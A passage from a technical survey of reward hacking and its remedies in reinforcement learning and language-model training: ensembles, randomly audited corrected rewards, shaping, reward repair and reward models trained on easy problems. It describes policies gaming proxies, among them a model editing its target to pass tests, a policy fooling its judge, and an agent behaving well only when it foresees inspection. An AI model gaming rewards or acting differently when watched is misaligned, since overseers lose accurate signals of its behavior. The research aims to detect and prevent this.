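An ensemble is a group of predictors trained separately for the same job, usually from different random starting points. They tend to agree on episodes like the labeled ones and may disagree on others, so the spread of their predictions is a rough measure of uncertainty. Christiano and colleagues averaged three predictors, each fitted to a different random sample of the comparisons. They also used the predictors' disagreement to choose queries, but on some tasks this worked worse than choosing at random.

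Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining $K$ predictions: the mean $\bar R$, the lowest prediction, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement,

$$\hat R_{\text{penalized}} = \bar R - \lambda\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(\hat R_k - \bar R\right)^2,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Here is how these might rate two of the cleaning robot's nights, with $\lambda = 2$:

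| | Robot vacuums | Robot uses the rug |
|---|---|---|
| Five predictions | 0.68, 0.69, 0.70, 0.71, 0.72 | 0.30, 0.75, 0.85, 0.90, 0.95 |
| Mean | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Lowest | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Mean minus penalty | 0.70 | 0.64 |

The mean favors the rug, while the other two favor vacuuming.

Coste and colleagues used a large reward model as the true reward and trained five smaller ones on its choices, in some runs with 25% of the labels deliberately wrong. When they sampled up to 12,500 responses and kept the highest-scoring one, the two cautious rules prevented over-optimization. In reinforcement learning, the rules reduced over-optimization, and adding a small penalty for drifting from the initial language model stopped it. With a single reward model, preventing over-optimization required a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably hurt performance.

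Ensembles fail when every member makes the same mistake. If all five predictors learned that less visible dirt means a cleaner office, all five will give the rug trick a high score and the penalty will be close to zero. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that shared errors let language models exploit a whole ensemble. Ensembles generalized better when their members differed from pretraining onward than when they differed only in the final stage of training. Commonly used ensembles that save compute by attaching several small predictors to one shared language model lack these differences in pretraining. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods, found that a reward model's size and starting point had the most effect on the results.

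Penalizing uncertainty can also hinder learning. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) reports that a penalty eliminated over-optimization but may have discouraged unfamiliar responses, good or bad. Giving uncertain episodes less weight in the update, as in the 2016 proposal, makes the agent learn less from them, whether their predicted reward is high or low, instead of teaching it to avoid them.

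*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) takes the weighting approach. In its example, a language model writes four responses to a request for a brief, practical tip. The reward model gives a good response 8 points but mistakenly gives a long, repetitive one 20, which raises the average of all four to 9. A common training method subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, so the repetitive response gets an advantage of +1.66 and the good one gets −0.15. As a result, training discourages the good response.

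Their reward model instead predicts a range for each score, and responses with a wide range count for less. This reduced over-optimization in their experiments. They prove that the ranges contain the true reward at a chosen rate, but the proof assumes that new responses come from the same distribution as the labeled ones used to calibrate the ranges. Training changes the distribution of new responses, so the guarantee is weakest where the policy has changed most.

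### Predictors that reason first

The predictors of 2017 were small networks that turned game images or robot positions into a number. Many recent reward models are language models that write out their reasoning before they judge. The model in *RM-R1* (2025) first writes grading criteria or solves the problem itself, then checks the responses against its own work. It beat much larger models by up to 4.9% on average across three benchmarks. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) showed that reward models can learn to reason this way without examples to copy.

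However, benchmarks use fixed sets of responses, while a policy in training keeps producing new ones. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested reward models during training. They used the scores of a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the true reward and trained smaller models to predict them from about 164,000 examples. Predictors that didn't reason led to severe over-optimization at every size, from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, and larger ones only delayed it. Reasoning predictors of 4 and 8 billion parameters led to policies whose true reward kept rising.

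Accuracy on a fixed test did not explain the difference. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the large model, an 8-billion-parameter predictor that reasoned scored 89.3. A 14-billion-parameter predictor that didn't reason, but received grading criteria written by the large model, scored 89.7 and still led to over-optimization. Predictors that learned to reason without copying the large model's reasoning also failed in training, so a human expert might have to explain each score, which would make every label more expensive.

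The high scores were also partly misleading, because the best-scoring policy had learned to write responses that fooled the large model too.

Reasoning also means that the proxy reward takes a lot of computing power. The best predictor generated an average of 982 tokens, or word fragments, before each score, and Liu and colleagues needed as many machines to run their reasoning predictors as to train the policy.

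## Correcting a cheap proxy with a few true rewards

When a policy learns from a reward predictor, it is trained on the predicted reward for each unlabeled episode, even if the prediction is wrong. The trainer can instead use the few true rewards to measure the proxy's errors and cancel them on average. This works with any proxy that scores every episode, such as a glance at the floor, a unit test or a reward predictor.

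### The corrected reward

Let $q$ be the proxy reward for a whole episode and $r$ its true reward. When the episode is over, the trainer draws a label for it with probability $p$. Write $z = 1$ if the draw succeeds and $z = 0$ if not. The policy then trains on

$$\tilde r = q + \frac{z}{p}\,(r - q).$$

An unlabeled episode keeps its proxy reward. On a labeled one, the proxy's error counts $1/p$ times, to make up for the episodes nobody checked. Since $z$ equals $p$ on average,

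$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r] = q + \frac{p}{p}\,(r-q) = r,$$

so the corrected reward is right on average however bad the proxy is. Only $z$ is random, and its variance is $p(1-p)$, which gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(\tilde r) = \frac{(r-q)^2}{p^2}\,p(1-p) = \frac{1-p}{p}\,(r-q)^2.$$

Suppose the cleaning robot has a 5% chance of being inspected each night. One night, the glance gives a reward of 0.8, and a full inspection would give 0.7. The robot trains on a reward of 0.8 if no inspector comes and −1.2 if one does. The average is 0.95 × 0.8 − 0.05 × 1.2 = 0.7, with a standard deviation of 0.44. Without a proxy ($q = 0$), the robot would train on 14 after an inspection and 0 otherwise. The average would still be 0.7, but the standard deviation would be 3.1.

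The same construction appears across statistics. *Variance-Optimal Counterfactual Policy Design for Sample-Efficient Online A/B Testing* (2026) proves that adding a weighted error to a prediction gives an unbiased estimate even when the prediction is wrong. Prediction-powered inference combines a small labeled sample with predictions on a large unlabeled one, and *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) applies it to ranking language models. Doubly robust estimation applies a similar correction to stored data such as clinical records.

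### Common tricks and rare ones

Suppose a language model produces 10,000 episodes and the trainer labels a random 1% of them with the true reward, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Half of the episodes use a trick that gets a proxy reward of 0.9 but succeeds only 10% of the time. The other half are honest attempts, which succeed 90% of the time but get the same proxy reward.

About 50 of the trick episodes get a label. The average of those labels has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.1 \times 0.9/50} \approx 0.04$, which is easily small enough to distinguish a true average of 0.1 from the proxy's 0.9.

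Training can use this information without anyone sorting the episodes. A labeled failure enters the update as 0.9 − 100 × 0.9 = −89.1, a labeled success as 10.9, and an unlabeled episode as 0.9. These values average about 0.1 over the 5,000 trick episodes. The standard error of that average is 0.12, larger than 0.04 because the number of labels also varies from batch to batch.

The proxy reduces noise on the honest episodes but adds noise on the others:

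| Per episode | Trick | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| Average true reward | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Average reward from the proxy alone | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Standard deviation with labels alone ($q = 0$) | 3.2 | 9.4 |
| Standard deviation with the corrected reward | 8.5 | 3.0 |

One remedy is to rely less on a poor proxy. PPI++, a refinement of prediction-powered inference, tunes how much the predictions contribute by replacing $q$ with $\lambda q$ in both places. The corrected reward stays unbiased, and its noise is lowest at $\lambda = \mathbb{E}[rq]/\mathbb{E}[q^2]$, which is 0.56 here. A reward predictor that detected the trick would reduce the noise further, but it has to be trained on earlier labels. If it memorized the labels used for the correction, $r - q$ would be zero on every labeled episode and the correction would vanish.

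A rare trick is harder to catch. If 10 of the 10,000 episodes use it, the chance that none of them gets a label is $0.99^{10}$, or about 90%. In those batches, all 10 episodes enter the update with a value of 0.9. In most of the other batches, one of the 10 has a label and enters at −89.1. The average over many batches is correct, but a training run may reinforce the trick for several batches before the first label arrives.

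### Conditions on the random draw

The trainer has to know $p$, which must be above zero for every episode. The probability can vary between episodes, so the trainer may check suspicious ones more often, as long as each correction uses that episode's own $p$. If some kind of episode never gets a label, its proxy errors stay in the training reward.

More data from the proxy won't reveal those errors. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves this for a fixed automatic check that accepts every correct response and some wrong ones. The whole training record has the same distribution whether or not the accepted responses are correct, because the check gives the same result either way.

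The draw should also come after the episode, and the agent must not be able to foresee it. Suppose the robot learns that the inspector's car is in the parking lot on inspection nights. On those nights it cleans properly and earns 0.9 on both scores. On the other 95% of nights, it hides dirt under the rug and earns a proxy reward of 0.9 but a true reward of 0.1. The inspector never finds a difference between the two scores, so the corrected reward is 0.9 every night, while the true average is 0.14. With language models, the trainer can easily make the draw late by storing a response and deciding afterward whether to have it judged.

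### Corrected rewards in language-model training

The policy-gradient update multiplies each episode's update direction by its reward, so replacing $r$ with an unbiased estimate leaves the average update unchanged. But many language models are trained with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward and usually divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Subtracting the average reward still leaves the average update unchanged, but dividing by the standard deviation removes that guarantee because the corrections also change the divisor.

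In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on Countdown-Code, where a model must combine given numbers to reach a target but can cheat by changing the target in its own solution file. Any response that passes a weak test gets a reward of 1.2, while a stricter check catches the cheats. The researchers applied the stricter check to a random 28% of passing responses and set the reward for a caught cheat at −0.8, below the 0.2 for an honest failure. They divided the 2.0 difference between the two rewards for a cheat by the 28% checking rate, so a caught cheat's reward in training was 1.2 − 2.0/0.28 = −5.94.

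Without GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, the corrected reward reduced cheating from about a quarter of responses to below 1% in every run. With the division, cheating remained at 19% in the only run. A very low reward increases the group's standard deviation, so the caught cheat's advantage can fall only to a fixed limit, and the uncaught cheats get nearly the same positive advantage as every other response. In a group of four cheats and four failures, the expected push toward cheating was +0.468 without checks, −0.468 with every passing response checked, and +0.016 with the corrected reward. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) finds a similar limit for randomly corrupted rewards. Its correction is exactly unbiased for Dr. GRPO, which omits the division, but only approximate for GRPO.

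An unbiased correction can still reduce accuracy. Runs with corrected rewards ended 6.1 to 11.8 percentage points lower in accuracy on new problems than runs with a deliberately biased rule. That rule starts with the groups in which the fewest responses pass, where an uncaught cheat gains the largest advantage, and doesn't divide by $p$. Runs that corrected advantages instead of rewards ended 8.0 to 11.5 points lower. The average update in these runs is the same as if every passing response were checked, but runs that did check them all stayed within about two points of the biased rule. Li and colleagues therefore attribute the lower accuracy to the noise and the choice of responses to check, not to the update that the correction aims for.

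Moya and colleagues correct the gradient directly. They take a direction that makes known errors more likely, remove the part that would change how often responses pass, and subtract the rest from the gradient. In their test, a small language model had to replace a string of digits, and the automatic check looked only at the last two. After ordinary GRPO, 99.4% of responses passed and 2.2% were correct. With the correction, 95.2% were correct when they checked a quarter of passing responses, and 97.2% when they checked all of them.

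Other methods use cheap information only to reduce noise in the gradient. *A Multi-Fidelity Control Variate Approach for Policy Gradient Estimation* (2025) combines a few episodes from an accurate simulator with many from a crude one. If $X$ is a gradient estimate from the accurate simulator and $Y$ a related one from the crude simulator, with known average $\mu_Y$, the combined estimate is

$$X + c\,(Y - \mu_Y).$$

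The added term has mean zero, so it introduces no bias. With the best choice of $c$, the variance is multiplied by $1 - \rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between $X$ and $Y$. A correlation of 0.9 therefore removes 81% of the variance. *ABC* (2026) applies a similar method to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, using estimated advantages as $Y$ and adding a term that keeps the gradient unbiased.

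### Potential-based shaping

A proxy can also be added to the true reward as a hint, but a careless hint can teach the agent the wrong behavior. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describes a 1998 experiment in which an agent learning to ride a bicycle got a reward for riding toward its goal but no penalty for riding away, so it rode in circles.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to avoid this. The designer gives every state a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and adds to each step's reward the change in potential,

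$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\gamma = 1$, as for the cleaning robot, the bonuses over an episode add up to

$$\sum_{h=1}^{H}\left[\Phi(s_{h+1}) - \Phi(s_h)\right] = \Phi(s_{H+1}) - \Phi(s_1),$$

because every potential in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus. If the potential is zero whenever an episode ends, the total is $-\Phi(s_1)$. The policy has no influence over the starting state, so shaping shifts the expected return of every policy by the same amount and the best policy stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that no other form of bonus has this guarantee without further assumptions about the task.

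Suppose the robot's potential is minus the number of wrappers on the floor. The robot earns 1 for picking up a wrapper and loses 1 for dropping it, so it gains nothing by repeating the two. If the night starts with ten wrappers and the robot picks up seven, it earns 7 for those and 3 more when the potential rises to zero at the end. The total is 10, the same as if it had picked up none.

The hint therefore affects how fast the robot learns but not what it should learn. As Klassen notes, the ideal potential for each state is the highest return the agent can expect from there, because the agent then hardly needs to look ahead. In a grid world where each step gave a reward of −1, Ng and colleagues approximated this return as minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, because moves succeeded only about 80% of the time.

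The same cancellation means shaping can't replace a missing true reward. On an unlabeled episode, the bonuses add up to the same total whatever the robot does. If a language model's whole response is one action, the bonus is $-\Phi$ of the prompt, which works like a baseline. Shaping can guide learning within a response only if each token counts as a step, as in *Length Value Model* (2026), which derives a potential from predictions of how long the response will be.

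Language models can also supply the hints. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) turns a model's judgments of progress into a potential function, so wrong judgments can slow learning but can't change which policy is best. Bonuses that a language model writes freely can change it. For example, *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that a bonus given at every step can make it worthwhile for the agent to prolong the episode.

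### Repairing a proxy from comparisons

The corrected reward cancels a proxy's errors on average but leaves the proxy itself unchanged. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, instead learn a correction $g$ for every step and add it to the proxy. Their method, preference-based reward repair, uses comparisons rather than numerical scores:

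1. Train a policy on the current reward, which at first is the unmodified proxy.
2. Collect episodes from this policy and from a reference policy, such as one that imitates existing practice.
3. Ask which episode in each pair is better.
4. Fit $g$ to all the comparisons so far, add it to the original proxy and repeat.

The reference policy doesn't have to be good. It only has to behave differently enough for the comparisons to reveal what the proxy gets wrong. The loss for fitting $g$ is

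$$L(g) = L_{\text{comp}}(q+g) + \lambda_1\,\underset{\text{proxy right}}{\mathrm{mean}}\left[g(\tau_1)^2 + g(\tau_2)^2\right] + \lambda_2\,\underset{\text{proxy wrong}}{\mathrm{mean}}\left[g(\tau_{\text{better}})^2\right],$$

where $L_{\text{comp}}$ is the usual comparison loss and $g(\tau)$ is the total correction over episode $\tau$. The second term discourages changes to pairs that the proxy already ranks correctly. The third applies to pairs it ranks wrongly. If the proxy prefers the rug trick to vacuuming, $g$ could fix the order by raising the score for vacuuming or lowering the score for the trick, and this term favors lowering it. That suits proxies that are too generous, which the researchers consider the usual case. Both weights shrink over time, so the comparisons can eventually outweigh the assumption.

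They tested the method in four simulated tasks with flawed proxies. In the traffic task, the proxy was average speed, and self-driving cars learned to block a highway on-ramp so nobody could merge. In the diabetes task, the proxy put treatment costs ahead of the patient's health. The other two tasks involved pandemic lockdowns and a garden where standing at the sprinkler made dry tomatoes look watered. A program made the comparisons from the known true reward.

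In all four tasks, reward repair matched or beat every alternative, including learning a reward from scratch and other ways of correcting the proxy. After two updates, it was ahead in every task except traffic, where learning from scratch did equally well. Fitting $g$ with the ordinary comparison loss made training less stable and lowered the true reward. However, in the diabetes task, training on a repaired reward for longer than during the repair eventually made the policy worse.

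The researchers also prove that once the policy stops changing, it is at least as good as the reference policy. But the proof assumes error-free judgments on every pair of episodes, which is unrealistic to expect from people.

### When a flawed proxy teaches faster

An imperfect proxy can at first raise the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) attribute this to the spread of the scores. Even if a reward model ranks every pair of responses correctly, training can be slow if it gives nearly equal scores to the policy's usual responses. They prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as $v^{-1/3}$, where $v$ is the variance of the scores across the policy's responses. Reducing $v$ a thousandfold makes this minimum time ten times as long.

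In experiments with language models, training on some proxies with a wider spread of scores raised the true reward more in the early rounds than training on the true reward itself, but the gains then leveled off sooner or began to reverse. The spread that helps is between different responses, whereas the variance of the corrected reward is random noise in the score of a single response and only makes learning harder.

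*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason. In a simple model of policy-gradient training, the push toward a response is its probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward. A common, mediocre response can therefore gain probability faster than a rare, excellent one. Suppose a policy gives a bad response with a reward of 0 69% of the time, a mediocre one with a reward of 0.6 30% of the time, and an excellent one with a reward of 1 just 1% of the time. The average reward is 0.19. The push toward the mediocre response is 0.30 × 0.41 = 0.123, about 15 times the push of 0.01 × 0.81 = 0.008 toward the excellent one. Shang and colleagues prove that the policy can stay stuck near mediocre responses for an arbitrarily long time.

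If a proxy wrongly gives the mediocre response 0, only the excellent response gets a positive advantage. Similarly, partial credit for partly correct answers can slow training if the model produces them much more often than fully correct ones. Correcting the reward removes helpful errors like this one along with harmful ones, because it restores the mediocre response's true score on average.

Other errors make little difference. Shang and colleagues show that a wrong score usually does no harm if it is below the policy's initial average, unless the response is actually among the best. Errors on very unlikely responses also matter little at first. In their bound, the initial probability below which a response is negligible shrinks exponentially with the length of training, so a trick that is harmless in a short run may dominate a long one.

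Errors in the proxy reward do the most harm when they give a high score to bad behavior that the policy can learn. Even if the score is too low for the policy to end up with that behavior, the policy can move toward it for a while, which slows progress.

A proxy may look reliable before training because the original policy rarely behaves in ways that the proxy scores wrongly. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) assumes only that the proxy correlates with the true reward on a reference policy's behavior. It trains the policy to do as well as possible under the worst true reward consistent with that correlation, which amounts to a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The guarantee covers only situations that the reference policy visits, because the correlation doesn't limit how bad the true reward can be elsewhere.

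## Carrying a learned reward into conditions where none is measured

The corrected reward works only if every episode has some chance of being labeled, and in some environments no episode does. Suppose an expert inspects the cleaning robot's work every night at its owner's head office but never visits the owner's dozen branch offices.

*Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, by Finn, Yu and colleagues, formally defines this case. The agent can see its reward in a set of labeled environments $L$, but not in a set of unlabeled environments $U$, where it can still practice. Each environment is a Markov decision process with the same goal but different conditions, such as the weight of a robot's arm. The agent should find the policy with the highest expected return in $U$.

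### An agent that learns from its own demonstrations

One option is reward regression, which fits a predictor to the rewards in the labeled environments and uses it to score episodes in the others. Finn and colleagues instead used inverse reinforcement learning, which starts from behavior and works out a reward that would explain it. The behavior usually comes from a human demonstrator, but here it comes from the agent itself. Their method, semi-supervised skill generalization (S3G), works as follows:

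1. Train a policy by ordinary reinforcement learning in the labeled environments.
2. Run it there and store the episodes as demonstrations.
3. Run the policy for the unlabeled environments and collect its episodes.
4. Adjust the learned reward so that it explains the demonstrations better.
5. Improve the policy for the unlabeled environments using the learned reward, then return to step 3.

The method assumes that a skilled agent produces an episode $\tau$ with probability

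$$p(\tau) = \frac{\exp(R(\tau))}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{\tau}\exp(R(\tau)),$$

where the sum covers every possible episode and makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the maximum-entropy model. It describes an agent that maximizes its expected return plus its entropy, a measure of how varied its behavior is. The distribution that maximizes

$$\sum_\tau p(\tau)R(\tau) - \sum_\tau p(\tau)\log p(\tau)$$

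has $\log p(\tau)$ equal to $R(\tau)$ plus a constant, which gives the formula above. In this simple form, the model assumes that an action always has the same result.

Suppose a night at the office has only three possible outcomes, with returns of 2, 1 and 0. Then $Z = 7.39 + 2.72 + 1 = 11.11$, and the agent produces these outcomes 67%, 24% and 9% of the time.

Inverse reinforcement learning runs this calculation backward. It has $N$ demonstrations and looks for the reward $\hat R_\phi$ that makes them most probable, by maximizing their average log-probability:

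$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat R_\phi(\tau_i) - \log Z.$$

Raising the reward of every episode by the same amount has no effect, because $\log Z$ rises by that amount too. The reward of the demonstrations has to rise relative to that of everything else the agent could have done.

Nobody can add up the rewards of every possible episode, so the method estimates $Z$ from $M$ sampled ones:

$$Z \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\frac{\exp(\hat R_\phi(\tau_j))}{u(\tau_j)}.$$

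Here $u(\tau_j)$ is the probability of episode $\tau_j$ under the policy that produced it. Dividing by it, which is called importance sampling, corrects for some episodes being sampled more often than others. Suppose the current policy produces the three kinds of night with probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. A sampled night then contributes 36.9, 9.1 or 2.0, depending on its kind. The expected contribution is 11.1, but the average of a small sample could be far from that. If the policy produced them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time, every night would contribute 11.1 and one night would be enough. Step 5 moves the policy toward those percentages because it trains on the learned reward plus an entropy bonus, so the estimate of $Z$ improves as the policy does. Finn and colleagues also included the demonstrations in the sample, because early in training there are few other episodes to use.

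The unlabeled episodes thus help shape both the reward and the policy. If the new policy often does something that never appears in the demonstrations, the next update lowers the reward for it. A robot that started pushing dirt under the rug at a branch office could earn undeserved reward from a fixed reward predictor indefinitely. S3G could lower the reward for this behavior without a label, provided the robot had not done the same thing at head office.

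### Four simulated tasks

Finn and colleagues tested S3G on four tasks in a physics simulator. In the first, a robot had to get around an obstacle whose height it could not observe. The height was 0.2 in the labeled environment and 0.5 in the unlabeled one. In the second, a two-jointed arm had to reach a target, and the arm's maximum possible mass was 100 times as large in the unlabeled environments. The third used the same arm but showed the target's position only in a camera image. In the fourth, a cheetah-like robot had to jump a wall that was 0.2 meters high in the labeled environment and 0.5 meters high in the unlabeled one.

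The table gives success rates over a wide range of labeled and unlabeled conditions. The oracle is a policy that could train on the true reward in all of them.

| Task | Labeled episodes | Unlabeled episodes for S3G | Labeled-only policy | Reward regression | S3G | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | 250 | 300 | 65% | 29% | 79% | 36% |
| Arm, varying mass | 200 | 900 | 75% | 60% | 98% | 80% |
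| Arm with camera | 250 | 1,300 | 69% | below 92% | 92% | 100% |
| Cheetah | 600 | 1,400 | 56% | 73% | 79% | 86% |

S3G beat the labeled-only policy on every task, so practice without rewards helped. But 16% to 45% of the episodes were labeled, so labels were not especially scarce. The learning algorithm in these experiments also needed a smooth formula for the reward in the labeled environments, so an expert's score of 0.7 for a night's work would not have been enough.

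On two tasks, reward regression did worse than a policy trained only on true rewards in the labeled environments, probably because its reward predictor had seen rewards only in the easier conditions. In the harder conditions, the regression policy also learned from the predictor's mistakes. S3G could correct some of those mistakes by comparing new episodes with the demonstrations.

More surprisingly, S3G beat the oracle on two tasks. Finn and colleagues attribute this to shaping, because the true reward is not always the easiest one to learn from when training is limited. For example, a robot whose reward depended only on its distance from the goal might press straight against an obstacle, because every way around it begins by moving away from the goal. A reward learned from successful episodes could favor the detour from the start. However, this kind of shaping is not derived from a potential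 function, so it is not guaranteed to preserve the best policy.

Extra practice may also explain part of the result. S3G trained on 550 episodes in total in the obstacle task and 1,100 in the varying-mass task, while the oracle trained on 250 and 300. The comparison with regression is fairer because both methods used the same number of episodes on three tasks and similar numbers on the camera task.

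The results for the obstacle, varying-mass and cheetah tasks are averages over three training runs with different random seeds. Three runs are too few to conclude much from the cheetah task's 79% against 73%, though chance is less likely to explain the obstacle task's 79% against 29%. All four tasks also had simple goals and changed only one condition each, so they don't show whether the method would work for a goal as complicated as an office its owner would be happy with.

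### When the demonstrations share a flaw

S3G learns its reward from the agent's own behavior, so the learned reward also favors the agent's bad habits. Suppose the expert at head office gives an extra 0.2 for cleaning under the desks, but the robot skips the desks in 99 of its 100 demonstrations. If these are the only two possible behaviors, the learned reward must be $\log 99 \approx 4.6$ higher for skipping to explain those proportions, even though the true reward is 0.2 higher for cleaning. At the branches, the robot will therefore learn to skip the desks, and if it tries cleaning under them too often, the next update will lower the reward for doing so.

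The expert's scores may have contained the information needed to avoid this. If the robot cleaned under a few desks early in its training, those nights have higher scores, and reward regression could learn from the difference. S3G uses the scores to train the first policy but not to fit the reward for the unlabeled environments. In theory, it converges to a policy that performs as well as the demonstrations, so if they are mediocre, the policy will be too.

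Even good demonstrations can produce a reward that is wrong in new conditions. If every trash can at head office stands beside a door, "take wrappers to the trash can" and "take wrappers to the door" explain the demonstrations equally well. At a branch where the trash cans stand elsewhere, the robot could pile wrappers by the door and get a high learned reward. The harder conditions may also require behavior that no demonstration contains. If a cheetah has only jumped low walls, its demonstrations don't include the higher jump needed for a tall one, so the method could wrongly give that jump a low reward.

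### Reward models trained on easy problems

A similar gap arises in language-model training when experts can reliably grade solutions to school mathematics problems but not to research problems. The reward model is then trained on labels from easy problems but has to score attempts at hard ones.

Early evidence was encouraging. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) studied models that answer questions, not reward models, and measured

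$$\frac{A_{\text{easy}} - A_{\text{none}}}{A_{\text{hard}} - A_{\text{none}}},$$

where each $A$ is the accuracy on hard questions after training on easy data, hard data or neither. If accuracy is 50% without training and 70% after training on hard data, a ratio of 0.7 means that easy data gets it to 64%. Models often reached ratios of 0.7 to 1, but the ratio could start to fall when the test questions were much harder than the training ones. The researchers also couldn't rule out that the models had seen some test questions before. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) describes the matter as unsettled, because other experiments found that hard training data worked better.

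*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) applied the idea to reward models, training them on easy math problems and using them to judge solutions to harder ones. One use is weighted voting, which picks the answer whose solutions have the highest total score. Suppose a language model solves a problem ten times. Six solutions give the answer 12 and score 0.2 each, while four give 15 and score 0.8 each. A majority vote picks 12, but weighted voting picks 15, because its scores add up to 3.2 and those for 12 add up to only 1.2. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) reports that weighted voting with reward models trained on easier tasks improved results on harder tasks by 8% to 10% over majority voting.

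A reward model can help with voting while still making many mistakes. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, measured the mistakes directly, using 3,400 math solutions in which human experts had marked the earliest error, if there was one. They found that existing process reward models typically failed to generalize to problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH, two widely used collections of school and competition problems. *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025) lists results on this test, with the easiest problems on the left:

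| Model | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | OmniMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 82.4 | 77.6 | 67.5 | 66.3 |
| GPT-4o | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 |
| o1-mini | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 |

The top two are process reward models. The others are general language models from 2024 that the researchers asked to find the error. The first reward model loses 24 points from left to right, but GPT-4o loses 26, so the problems' being unlike the reward model's training data can't be the whole explanation. Errors in Olympiad solutions are also harder for any judge to find. The loss was smallest for o1-mini, which reasons at length before answering.

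*Retrieval-Augmented Process Reward Model for Generalizable Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) distinguishes unfamiliar questions from unfamiliar solutions, which can arise even when the question is familiar. It notes that small models tend to write much shorter chains of reasoning than large ones. A reward model that learned from one model's solutions may therefore misjudge another's. The paper proposes looking up similar questions and steps and giving them to the reward model as references. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, instead trained a second model to write errors that would fool the reward model, while the reward model learned to catch them. Using this reward model raised problem-solving accuracy by an average of 3.4 percentage points over the best alternative, and by 5.3 points on unfamiliar kinds of tasks.

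*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to judge responses on tasks with checkable answers, then used its judgments as rewards on other tasks, including instruction-following tasks with no automatic check. Policies trained this way outperformed those trained with conventional reward models or rule-based checks. The judge worked best when trained on responses from the policy it would later score. With that training, it beat gpt-oss-120b, a larger model used without it.

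Exact checks can make mistakes on harder problems too. The same researchers compared a rule-based answer checker with OpenAI's o3 on answers that have many correct forms, such as matrices and piecewise functions. In 168 cases where the two disagreed, o3 was right 94% of the time, according to human labels.

### Unfamiliar subjects and scenes

Reward models also lose accuracy on subjects far from their training data. The 2025 survey describes a process reward model trained on mathematics that did well on physics and chemistry but much worse on psychology and history. *RM-OPD* (2026) trained reward models on three specialist subjects and tested them on chat and writing. On ordinary chat, the original model judged 59.4% of cases correctly. Training on all three subjects together lowered this to 58.1%, while training a specialist for each subject and then combining their abilities raised it to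 61.0%. The combined model was also 5 to 7 points better than the jointly trained one at choosing the best of several pieces of writing, but about 3 points worse at comparing pairs of creative texts.

Results with robots vary just as much. The learned reward in *Generalizable Dense Reward for Long-Horizon Robotic Tasks* (2026) helped a robot adapt to two kinds of navigation task missing from its original training data. The robot's success rate was up to 10 percentage points higher than with the best earlier method, even though some competing methods used rewards hand-designed for those tasks. *Rewarding DINO* (2026), which predicts rewards from camera images and a written goal, includes a harder test in which the model scores attempts to close a drawer after training only on opening one. The paper reports that this kind of transfer was challenging with its small dataset.

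*RoboScape-R* (2025) compares several rewards in a scene that was new to the robot. A reward model with no training on that scene gave meaningless scores to a successful episode. A hand-written rule and a reward from a world model both scored it sensibly. A world model is a network trained on large amounts of data to predict how scenes change. Only the policy trained with the world model's reward completed the task in the new scene.

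## Paying to see the reward

In the active setting of the 2016 proposal, the agent chooses which rewards to request. Researchers usually study this choice by putting a price on each request. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) gives the example of a medical trial that compares two cheap treatments, where having doctors evaluate each additional patient costs £5,000. After 200 patients, the treatments look almost equally good. At some point, evaluating another patient is no longer worth £5,000, but standard reinforcement learning does not account for that cost.

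Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, which began as a 2016 workshop paper, add the cost to the agent's goal. At every step, the agent chooses an action and also whether to look at its reward. A look costs a fixed amount $c > 0$, and the agent tries to maximize

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left(r_t - c\,z_t\right),$$

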